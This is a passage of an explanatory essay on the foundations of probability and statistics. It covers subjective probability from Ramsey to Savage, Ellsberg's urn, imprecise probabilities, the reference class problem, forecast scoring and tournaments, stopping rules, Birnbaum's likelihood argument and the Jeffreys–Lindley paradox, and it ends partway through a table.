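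Ramsey's deeper objection to beliefs that break the laws of probability applies even to people who avoid bookmakers. Anyone with such beliefs will make different choices depending on how the same options are worded, which he thought absurd. He also thought people can't really refuse to bet, because going to the station is a bet that the train will run.

Ramsey didn't need the principle of indifference. In his view, formal logic could require only consistency, so people could start with any consistent set of expectations. He knew this left out a good deal, and he wanted a further "human logic" for judging whether habits of thought lead to true opinions.

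### What de Finetti and Savage added

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory and published it in 1931. He asked people for a single price at which they would take either side of a bet, and derived the laws of probability from their need to avoid a sure loss. He also used a theorem about exchangeability, covered in a later section, to explain how people with purely personal probabilities can learn from frequencies.

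Few economists noticed Ramsey's essay for twenty years, according to *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (Zappia, 2026). That changed around 1954, when the American statistician Leonard Savage published *The Foundations of Statistics*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that someone with consistent preferences among lotteries acts as if maximising expected utility, but they took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences too.

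He began with preferences among *acts*, which are choices whose results depend on facts the person doesn't know. His axioms were, in rough form:

1. The person can compare any two acts, and if they prefer f to g and g to h, they prefer f to h.
2. If two acts have the same result when some event happens, that shared result doesn't affect the choice between them. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
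3. How they rank two prizes doesn't depend on which event delivers them.
4. Which of two events they would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
5. They are not indifferent between all outcomes.
6. They can divide the world into events so improbable that changing the result of an act in any one of them would not reverse a definite preference.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if they gave each possible state of the world s a single probability P(s), gave each outcome a utility u, and picked the act f with the highest value of

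Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

The single number comes from comparing a bet on rain with bets on coin tosses. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Suppose someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on any 700 of these sequences, but would rather stake it on 701 of them than on rain. Their credence in rain is then about 68.4%, and more tosses would make this figure more precise.

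A follower of Keynes might prefer betting on rain to betting on 500 sequences, and betting on 800 sequences to betting on rain, but have no settled preference in between. Savage's first axiom forbids this. Zappia (2021), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, reports that Savage considered letting some acts be incomparable, but guessed that this would be a "blind alley" because the theory would lose a lot of power and gain little realism. Savage also acknowledged that Keynes would have objected to a version of the sixth axiom. The theorem can't settle the argument with Keynes because its axioms assume the point in dispute.

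### Does coherence require a single number?

The Dutch book argument has the same gap, because it leads to one number only if people must buy and sell at the same price. Suppose someone will pay up to 40p for the £1 ticket on rain, will sell it for 60p or more, and won't trade at prices in between. They have the same prices for the ticket on no rain. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets receives at most 80p and pays out £1. One who buys both tickets from them pays at least £1.20 and collects £1. Nobody can therefore guarantee that they lose money.

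Avoiding a sure loss therefore doesn't require a precise credence. In *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*, Gerrard (2023) likewise argues that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities could form a consistent system. Ramsey's remark about the station doesn't show that a precise credence is needed either. Someone who sets off for a train shows that their confidence is high enough to justify the trip, which is compatible with many numbers or a range.

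Economists also had reason to doubt that a single number was always available. In 1921, the year of Keynes's *Treatise*, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they can at best estimate them. He argued that entrepreneurs earn true profits only because they face uncertainty. In Savage's theory, the distinction doesn't affect how people should choose.

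In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg used a thought experiment to challenge the idea that every uncertainty can be given a number. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. If people can bet on drawing either a red ball or a black one, many choose red. If they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls will win.

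No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black. "Red or yellow" should then be more probable than "black or yellow", but they bet on "black or yellow". The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay out on yellow.

A range of probabilities fits both choices. Suppose someone thinks the probability of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12, and likewise for yellow, and values each bet at its lowest probability of winning. A ticket that pays £1 is then worth 33p on red, 25p on black, 58p on "red or yellow" and 67p on "black or yellow". Buying tickets at these prices never leads to a sure loss.

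Bayesians usually reply that Savage's axioms describe how people should choose, so evidence that people break them proves little. They can also point out that someone in Ellsberg's example who is free to pick a colour can toss a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. That person will then win with probability exactly 1/3, whatever the mixture, the same chance as betting on red. But someone who has to bet on black, against an opponent who filled the urn, still has a reason to prefer red. Ellsberg regarded his example as a conclusive objection to treating all uncertainty as risk. Zappia notes that Ellsberg's 1962 thesis drew more on Keynes than on Knight.

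In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) took a more modest view of Savage's achievement. He argued that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and that the analogy is close for only some decisions.

### The costs of using a range

Statisticians and philosophers call these ranges *imprecise probabilities*. The lower end is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the least they would sell it for. In general, the person has a set of probability distributions, and the range runs from the lowest probability these give the event to the highest. Bernard Koopman and I. J. Good built formal theories of this kind on ideas that go back to Keynes.

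One drawback of using a set of distributions is that it may not settle a decision. Suppose a town should evacuate if the probability of a flood is above 10%, but its engineers can only put it between 5% and 20%. The town should evacuate under some distributions in the set and stay under others, so it needs an extra rule. If it always assumes the worst, its decisions depend entirely on the most alarming distribution that anyone included.

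Indecision can also mean missing a sure profit. The person who buys at 40p and sells at 60p would turn down a 45p ticket on rain and then a 45p ticket on no rain, even though the two together cost 90p and pay £1. Someone with a single credence would always buy at least one. Someone with imprecise credences can take the sure 10p if they see both offers together, but they need some way of planning ahead if the offers come separately.

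A more serious problem is that a very wide range may never narrow. A Beta(a, b) prior, the kind used in the drug trial, gives a success the probability a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might include every such prior in their set. One of them is Beta(1, 1,000,000,000), which after 1,000 heads in a row still gives the next head a probability of about one in a million. Other priors in the set give it a probability close to 1. The range was 0 to 1 before the tosses and stays practically the same after any number of them.

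The usual remedy is to leave out the stubborn priors. If a + b must equal 2, then after k successes in n trials the range is

k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2)

For the 14 recoveries among 20 patients, this range is 64% to 73% if a + b must equal 2, and 35% to 85% if it must equal 20. We have to choose that sum before seeing the evidence, so imprecision still leaves us with the problem of choosing a prior, now in the form of choosing a + b.

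Evidence can even widen a range. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, and you have no idea whether some unrelated claim is true, so your range for its probability is 0 to 1. Your friend, who knows whether the claim is true, tells you that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. Heads now has the same probability as the claim, so your probability for heads goes from exactly 1/2 to a range of 0 to 1.

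### Weight as resistance to change

Bayesians can also keep single probabilities and represent weight by how far new evidence would move them. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both give the next trial a 0.5 probability of success, but the second reflects much more evidence. After ten successes, they become Beta(11, 1) and Beta(510, 500), and the probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.505. Keynes noticed that people who know more about a phenomenon usually change their opinion less with each new experience.

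This also makes weight useful for deciding whether to gather more evidence, and for many problems the idea needs no other use. If a decision depends on the success rate, ten more trials may be worth paying for when the belief is Beta(1, 1) but are worth much less when it is Beta(500, 500).

It doesn't cover everything Keynes and Ellsberg had in mind, though. On a single draw with nothing to learn afterwards, the two beliefs lead to the same bets, whereas someone who chooses as Ellsberg described would still pay extra for the better-known urn. More evidence can also make a belief less firm, as when an engineer with 1,000 test results discovers that someone has since replaced the machine. And a person with hardly any evidence still has to pick a prior, which can change the result. With Jeffreys's prior, Beta(½, ½), ten successes give 0.95 instead of 0.92.

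### Did Keynes give in?

Keynes at first thought Ramsey was wrong and said so in a letter to the philosopher C. D. Broad in January 1922, although he admitted that the criticisms could be very damaging. By 1926 he was telling his German translator that much of his own book was unsatisfactory. Ramsey died in 1930, aged 26, and when Keynes reviewed his collected essays the next year, he agreed that the probability calculus is a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent. He now thought that the starting point for those beliefs is part of "our human outfit", perhaps a product of natural selection. "So far I yield to Ramsey—I think he is right," he wrote, but he added that Ramsey had not yet managed to distinguish rational belief from belief in general.

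Historians disagree about how much Keynes conceded. Bateman (2021), in *Pragmatism and Probability*, argues that Keynes embraced Ramsey's theory and built on it in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Bateman has pointed to mathematical expectation in that book's account of investment, but Gerrard replies that the relevant chapter never mentions it. At the other extreme, Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell think Keynes kept his logical theory. O'Donnell takes "I yield" to mean only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms. That reading is hard to reconcile with a passage in which Keynes contrasts Ramsey's view with his own earlier one and says Ramsey is right.

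Jochen Runde's reading lies in between and fits the evidence better. He argues that Keynes gave up the logical relations but still thought many probabilities have no number. Gerrard supports the second claim by pointing out that the review doesn't mention Ramsey's betting method. This omission is weak evidence, but Keynes's later letters to Hugh Townshend, a civil servant, also support the claim. *Boole, Ramsey and the Keynes-Townshend exchanges on subjective probability* uses these letters to argue that Keynes accepted betting odds only where the evidence was complete, and otherwise thought in intervals.

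In one of these letters, from 1938, Keynes also linked weight to investors' willingness to give up some return to hold cash. Investors expect a higher average return for taking a risk, but they don't expect to get back the return they give up by holding cash. They are paying, he wrote, for "an increased sense of comfort and confidence".

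## Can an event that happens only once have a probability?

Keynes and Ramsey thought probability was about belief, so they could readily apply it to a single event, such as an election or one person's death. Frequentists had trouble doing this because a frequency is defined over a series of cases.

### The frequentist refusal

In *The Logic of Chance* (third edition, 1888), the Cambridge logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary 30-year-old, John Smith, who has cancer and lives in India. Out of every 100 men aged 30, 98 live another year. Venn supposed that the figure was 90 for residents of India and 20 for men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups and to many others. In Venn's view, probability theory cannot determine whether Smith will die this year, so people have to ask instead what share of similar men die. Venn advised using the narrowest group that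 is still large enough to give a stable figure.

That advice doesn't help when two groups overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, and we can't work out from them what happens to English people with tuberculosis. An insurer could use either figure and be right on average, at least until English customers with tuberculosis noticed that they would pay less if they applied as tuberculosis patients. But Venn denied that either figure described one person's prospects.

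Von Mises, who had refused to discuss the probability of a war with Liberia, built a formal theory on this idea. He defined probability only within a *collective*, an infinite sequence of observations that meets two conditions. First, the share of observations with each result must approach a fixed limit, which is that result's probability. Second, the limit must stay the same if observations are selected by a rule based only on earlier results. For example, a gambler who bets on red only after three blacks will, in the long run, win the same share of bets as one who bets on red every time.

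In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, von Mises gave the example of a sequence of healthy 40-year-old men, some of whom die before they turn 41. Death has a probability within that sequence, but he wrote elsewhere that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all for us" when it refers to one man. He also refused to give a probability that Napoleon was a real person and not a solar myth.

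The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* objects that this rules out too much. A million men are not an infinite sequence either, so by the same definition a whole country's death rate isn't a probability. Von Mises compared his infinite sequences to the infinite lines of geometry, which are useful although every real line ends. This fairly defends the mathematics, but it makes his refusal to assign a probability to a single event harder to justify. It isn't obvious why a frequentist may imagine an endless supply of 40-year-old men but not endless repetitions of one election.

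William Feller, who wrote a standard 1950 textbook on probability, was just as dismissive of assigning a probability to the sun rising tomorrow. Laplace had used his rule of succession to put the odds at 1,826,214 to 1, based on 5,000 years of sunrises, though he added that anyone who understood the solar system would be far more confident. Feller objected, much as Fisher had, that this treats our world as a random pick from many, and he called such a model "uninteresting and meaningless". *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) quotes his complaint that "metaphysical applications" had somewhat discredited Bayes' rule.

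### Borrowing a probability from a group

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach was a frequentist too, but he recognised that people have to act on single cases. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949) he let them apply a group's frequency to one of its members, as a useful fiction. A doctor who knows that 80% of similar patients recover can act as if this patient will recover, because doing the same for all such patients will be right most of the time. Like Venn, Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group with reliable statistics.

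Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons is to die within ten years. In this invented example, its records cover 10,000 people who were 60, and 10% of them died within ten years. The rate was 20% among the 1,000 smokers and 4% among the 500 marathon runners. Only 25 people were both, and 4 of them (16%) died.

All four rates are correct. The narrowest group has only 25 members, so the 95% confidence interval for its death rate runs from 5% to 36%. The larger groups don't help much, because the rates for smokers and for runners are both compatible with anywhere from 0 to 20 deaths among those 25 people. The insurer could narrow the group further, for example to smoking runners with long-lived parents, until it contained only the customer. This is the *reference class problem*: a case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies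 don't determine which group to use.

### Propensities and personal prices

The philosopher of science Karl Popper wanted single events to have probabilities of their own because of physics, where a radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. He wrote to Savage in 1958, in a letter printed by Stigler, that statistical effects in physics have nothing to do with anyone's knowledge or beliefs. He proposed that a probability is a *propensity*, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain result.

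Popper used dice to argue that a single event can have a probability. In his example, a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time is thrown thousands of times, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. About a quarter of all the throws are sixes, but each fair throw clearly has a 1/6 probability of being one. A frequentist can answer that the fair throws belong to a different sequence, made up only of throws of fair dice. Popper replied that we choose that sequence because of how its throws were produced. He concluded that the probability belongs to the conditions that produce the event, and that these conditions may occur only once.

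It is hard to say what a propensity of 1/6 means, though. If it means that one-sixth of the throws in a long series will be sixes, the claim is false. Rosenthal points out in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* that probabilities don't guarantee such frequencies. A fair die could land on six every time. If it means a tendency in one particular throw, that throw can't test it.

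The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty in 1985. A sick patient may have a propensity to test positive, but a positive test has no propensity to have come from a sick patient, because the result doesn't cause the sickness. Bayes' theorem nevertheless uses the first probability to calculate the second, so propensities don't seem to obey the usual rules of probability.

De Finetti denied that probabilities exist in the world at all. For him, the probability of a single event was the price at which a given person would bet on it. He also thought that every coin toss is a one-off event, with its own time and place, and that people use their judgement when they group tosses together. His theory easily assigns probabilities to single events, but it hardly restricts what those probabilities can be, because it accepts any coherent credence.

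### Does everyone have a reference class problem?

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every interpretation of probability faces a version of the reference class problem unless it gives people no guidance. De Finetti escapes it only because he would accept either 3% or 90% for the smoking runner. A Bayesian who sensibly requires credences to match known frequencies must say which group those frequencies come from. A believer in propensities must decide which facts about the runner belong to the set-up.

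The same dispute has come up in medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities for individual patients as credences. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that the real problem is deciding which objective facts should determine the credence, and that Fuller's proposal doesn't solve it.

The best Bayesian reply is that nobody has to choose one group, because a credence can use all the evidence at once. The insurer might start by assuming that running reduces the odds of death by the same factor for smokers as for everyone else. The odds of death are 1 to 9 for the whole population and 1 to 24 for runners, which gives a factor of 3/8. Multiplying the smokers' odds of 1 to 4 by 3/8 gives 3 to 32, or a probability of about 9%. The 4 deaths among 25 smoking runners then raise this estimate to 11% if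 the insurer trusts it as much as 50 observed cases, or to 14% if the insurer trusts it as much as 10.

This is better than picking one rate and ignoring the others, but the answer still depends on how far the insurer judges it can trust its assumption about smoking and running. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, says that all the relevant evidence should determine the class, but that it is unclear how to tell what is relevant without already using probabilities. His solution is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The runner then has one probability as a smoker and another as a smoker who runs, and neither is the single correct one. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on.

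The reference class problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem in that case, although they can't solve it for one individual. For example, if one model gives thousands of people a 10% risk and another gives the same people 20%, the group is large enough to test both predictions, and at least one model must be wrong about it.

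### Scoring a set of forecasts

A dry day doesn't refute a 70% forecast of rain. But a long list of forecasts can do well or badly, and the two most common ways to measure this are the *Brier score*, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, and the *logarithmic score*:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Here p is the forecast, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts.

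| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 1% | Yes | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. The four forecasts in the table average 0.38 and 1.53, which is worse, mostly because of the last one. The two scores differ most over rare events. If something happens after a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1%, the Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, but the logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

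Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster's real credence is q and they report p, they should expect a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p = q. For someone with a credence of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, the same two reports give 0.61 and 0.76. Statisticians call both scores *proper* because an honest report minimizes the expected score. A simpler measure, the distance between p and x, is not proper. With the same credence, the person would expect 0.42 for an honest report but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

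The Brier score also provides an argument for coherence that doesn't involve bookmakers. The person from the first section has a credence of 0.7 that a drug works and 0.5 that it doesn't. Their two Brier scores add up to 0.34 if the drug works and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give lower, and therefore better, totals of 0.32 and 0.72. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that score better whatever happens.

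### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Their average Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster, who says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, is also perfectly calibrated. Their score is better, at 0.09, because they can tell likely wet days from likely dry ones.

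A third forecaster says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one, which scores 0.16. These forecasts distinguish the two kinds of day perfectly but are badly calibrated, because it always rains after a 60% and never after a 40%. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the numbers, but a forecast that never changes can't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

### Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

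The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 political experts. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) covers more than 27,000 questions, which typically asked whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers the same probability, and worse than simple statistical extrapolation.

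Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a tournament with nearly 500 questions about world affairs, most open for between a month and a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five university teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups, and gave some a short course in probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that training and teamwork both improved calibration and discrimination.

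The researchers put the top 2% of forecasters from each year into elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015), this group had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for everyone else. The tournament's version of the score counts both possible outcomes, so these figures correspond to about 0.13 and 0.19 on the scale used above.

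The first-year gap is partly luck, because the researchers chose the superforecasters for their scores that year. But the gap grew in later years, when luck should have evened out, although working in elite teams probably contributed. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with the roughly 2% expected if scores were pure luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) likewise found consistent differences in skill among 743 people who made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

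The exact numbers also carried information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from the project into broad categories like the verbal ones intelligence analysts use. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and not only for short-range questions or extreme probabilities.

Forecasts were less accurate for events further in the future. In *Superforecasting*, superforecasters did better 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters did 100 days ahead, and the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier research declined towards chance at about five years. How fast accuracy falls depends on the subject. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat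 generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nuclear status and borders rarely change, which makes them easier to forecast than most of politics.

### What a record shows about one forecast

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a coup at 10%, another says 30%, and no coup happens. That outcome was only 1.3 times as probable under the first forecast as under the second, so it is weak evidence for the first. If they give the same two forecasts for each of 50 unrelated events and 5 happen, the results are over 300 times as probable under the first forecaster's probabilities. A frequentist can accept this comparison because it is based on results over many cases.

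Even an excellent record doesn't establish that any one forecast is right. If half of the events that a forecaster calls 3% likely have a real chance of 1% and the rest have a chance of 5%, the forecaster will be well calibrated even though every one of those forecasts is wrong. Small probabilities also take a long time to test. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is still a 5% chance that none of them will happen.

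Trusting a new forecast because of the forecaster's record itself treats their earlier forecasts as a reference class. That is reasonable for another question about an election six months away. It is less reasonable for unprecedented disasters or AI catastrophe, because a record of questions that mostly closed within a year contains few similar cases.

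## When do the two schools draw opposite conclusions from the same data?

In the drug trial, the frequentist and Bayesian intervals were nearly the same. But the two schools can disagree about which hypothesis the data support. This can happen when only one side thinks the plan for collecting the data matters, or when they test an exact hypothesis on a very large sample.

### Nine heads and three tails

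Someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. Dennis Lindley and the psychologist Lawrence Phillips used this example in 1976 to point out that a frequentist has to ask why the tossing stopped before judging whether the coin favours heads.

If the plan was to toss 12 times, the results at least as extreme as this one are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. A fair coin has 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 tosses, so the one-sided p-value is

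(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 = 0.073

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the extreme results are those that take 12 tosses or more. That happens when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails, as they do in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences:

(1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.033

Suppose a coin is tossed 12 times and the third tail comes on the last toss. With a threshold of 0.05, a frequentist rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the plan was to stop at the third tail, but not if the plan was to toss 12 times.

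Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. If the plan was to toss 12 times, nine heads and three tails can come in 220 orders, so the likelihood is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves 55 orders and a likelihood of 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The 220 or 55 cancels out of Bayes' theorem because it is a factor of both the likelihood and P(D). With a uniform prior, the probability that the coin favours heads is 95.4% under either plan.

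Many Bayesians think it absurd that an experimenter's plans should affect the conclusions drawn from the data. The statistician John Pratt told a story about an engineer who measures some electron tubes with a meter that reads only up to 100 volts. All the readings are between 75 and 99, but a frequentist still has to correct for higher voltages that the meter would have cut off. The engineer then says he would have used a second meter with a wider range if necessary, so the correction isn't needed. But the second meter turns out to have been broken that day, so the frequentist has to put the correction back.

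Some Bayesians also have to ask about the sampling plan. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that "objective" priors derived from Jeffreys's rule change with the plan. For nine heads and three tails, the posterior mean of θ is 73% if the plan was to toss 12 times and 76% if it was to stop at the third tail.

### Birnbaum's argument

The *likelihood principle* generalises the Bayesian answer. If two results have proportional likelihoods for the same unknown quantity, they are the same evidence about it. P-values violate this principle because they depend on results that didn't occur. In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that many frequentists were committed to it anyway, because it follows from two other principles they accepted.

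Birnbaum based one of his principles, the *conditionality principle*, on an example by the British statistician David Cox. A coin toss decides which of two instruments a scientist will use. In the version the philosopher Deborah Mayo gives in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (Mayo, 2014), the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for one instrument and 1,000 for the other. Suppose the scientist gets the bad instrument, reads 1,960, and wants to test whether the true value is zero. The p-value is 0.05 for that instrument alone, but 0.025 for the whole procedure, because the good instrument would almost never give such a high reading if the true value were zero. Cox thought that an instrument nobody used was irrelevant, so the answer should be 0.05. Birnbaum's principle is that a result means the same whether the experiment was chosen by a coin toss or was the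 only one available.

The other is the *sufficiency principle*. Within one experiment, people can ignore any detail whose probability, given the rest of the data, doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. In 12 planned tosses, for example, they can ignore the order of the heads and tails.

To apply Birnbaum's argument to the coin, suppose someone rolls a die, then tosses the coin 12 times if the number is odd or until the third tail if it is even.

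1. By conditionality, nine heads and three tails after an odd roll are the same evidence as they would be from 12 planned tosses without a die.
2. By conditionality again, the same result after an even roll is the same evidence as it would be from a plan to stop at the third tail.
3. Whenever this procedure produces nine heads and three tails, there is an 80% probability that the roll was odd (220 against 55), whatever the coin's bias. The roll therefore gives no information about the bias, and by sufficiency the result is the same evidence after either roll.

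So the plan makes no difference. A frequentist can satisfy only one of the two principles here. The p-value for the whole procedure is 0.053, the average of 0.073 and 0.033. Reporting 0.053 after either roll satisfies sufficiency and violates conditionality. Reporting 0.073 after an odd roll and 0.033 after an even one does the reverse.

Mayo argues that Birnbaum's proof fails. She reads Cox's principle as requiring the error rates of the experiment that produced the data, not those of the whole procedure. The sufficiency step relies on the whole procedure, so nobody can follow both. Dawid (2014) replied in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* that this is a different principle from Birnbaum's, which says only that two pieces of evidence are equivalent, not how to analyse them. Peña and Berger (2017) found in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's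 theorem* that Mayo had changed the sufficiency principle. All three critics are right about the logic, but Mayo's version may be closer to what frequentists accept.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objected to the chain of steps in the proof. He thought that the conditionality principle might link two experiments to a third without linking them to each other, just as two students may each have shared a professor with a third student but not with each other. Peña and Berger answered that "is the same evidence as" is an identity, so it carries over from step to step. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of the theorem for finite models and checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They leave open whether frequentists should treat conditionality as an identity.

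Birnbaum himself came to reject the likelihood principle because it gave scientists no way to control how often they would be misled. By 1975 he was calling it a "monster". Vos (2026) argues in *Strong Likelihood Principle* that the principle confuses a label with the thing it labels. Tossing a coin 12 times and tossing it until the third tail involve different families of probability distributions. Vos says that equating them because both use θ is like equating US and Canadian dollars because both are called dollars. The analogy is weak here, because θ describes the same coin under both plans.

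Few statisticians now follow the principle strictly. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian—frequentist via media* (Martin, 2023) found that 37 of the 45 papers published in the journal *Bayesian Analysis* in 2022 gave significant attention to how well their methods performed by frequentist standards.

### Sampling until a result appears

Frequentists have a strong reason to care about stopping rules. Suppose a researcher measures an effect that is really zero, tests it after every observation, and stops as soon as the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A single test would give a false positive 5% of the time. With repeated tests, the probability of a false positive is about 14% within five observations, 37% within 100 and 53% within 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the number of observations grows. Cox thought this example was enough to refute the likelihood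 principle. The same problem is why regulators restrict interim analyses in drug trials.

Savage's first reaction was similar. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes his recollection that when he heard in 1952 that stopping rules were irrelevant, he thought it a scandal that anyone could propose something "so patently wrong". Ten years later, he could hardly believe that some people resisted "an idea so patently right".

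The Bayesian reply uses the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If a hypothesis allows several values of the unknown quantity, the probability is an average over them, weighted by the prior. Bayes' theorem then becomes

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

In Mayo's example, the researcher stops after 169 observations, when an ordinary test finally gives a p-value of 0.05. If the observations have a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative to zero is a normal prior with the same standard deviation, the formula in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of zero. A Bayesian with this prior would therefore become slightly more confident that there is no effect, even though the result is statistically significant.

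It is also hard to get a misleading Bayes factor by collecting data until one appears. If the effect is zero, the Bayes factor against zero behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that a researcher who rejects a hypothesis only when the Bayes factor against it reaches 20 will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, whatever the stopping rule. Frequentists can accept this guarantee because it limits an error rate.

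However, this guarantee requires a prior that puts extra probability on an effect of exactly zero. With a flat prior alone, the 95% credible interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so the persistent researcher can always get an interval that excludes zero. A Bayesian can answer that 95% of the intervals will still contain the true value, even with this stopping rule, if the true effects are distributed like the prior. But someone who chose a flat prior for convenience has little reason to expect that condition to hold. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion, and finds that optional stopping also makes the results more sensitive to the choice of prior.

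Bayesians still have to consider some facts about how researchers collected the data. If a researcher runs 20 experiments and publishes only the best one, the likelihood has to include the probability that it would be selected. A stopping rule can also be informative, as when a doctor stops a trial after hearing bad news about the drug from another hospital. Gandenberger (2017) argues in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* that stopping rules can affect what a Bayesian should do even when they don't affect the posterior.

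### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose a coin lands heads 5,098 times in 10,000 tosses. A fair coin averages 5,000 heads with a standard deviation of 50, so this result is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean and the two-sided p-value is 0.05. A frequentist using the conventional threshold rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

A Bayesian might start with a probability of 1/2 that the coin is exactly fair, and spread the other 1/2 evenly over all values of θ. If the coin is fair, the probability of exactly 5,098 heads is close to

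e^(−1.96²/2) / (50 × √(2π)) = 0.00117

Under the uniform alternative, every number of heads from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, so the observed number has probability 1/10,001, or 0.00010. The Bayes factor is therefore 11.7 in favour of a fair coin, which raises the probability that the coin is fair from 50% to 11.7/12.7, or 92%.

More generally, for n tosses and a result z standard deviations from the expected number of heads, the Bayes factor in favour of a fair coin is about

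√(2n/π) × e^(−z²/2)

The p-value depends only on z, but the Bayes factor also grows with the square root of n. All four results in this table have a p-value of 0.05:

| Tosses | Heads | Share of heads | Bayes factor for a fair coin | Posterior for a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,299 | 51.96% | 5.8 | 85% |
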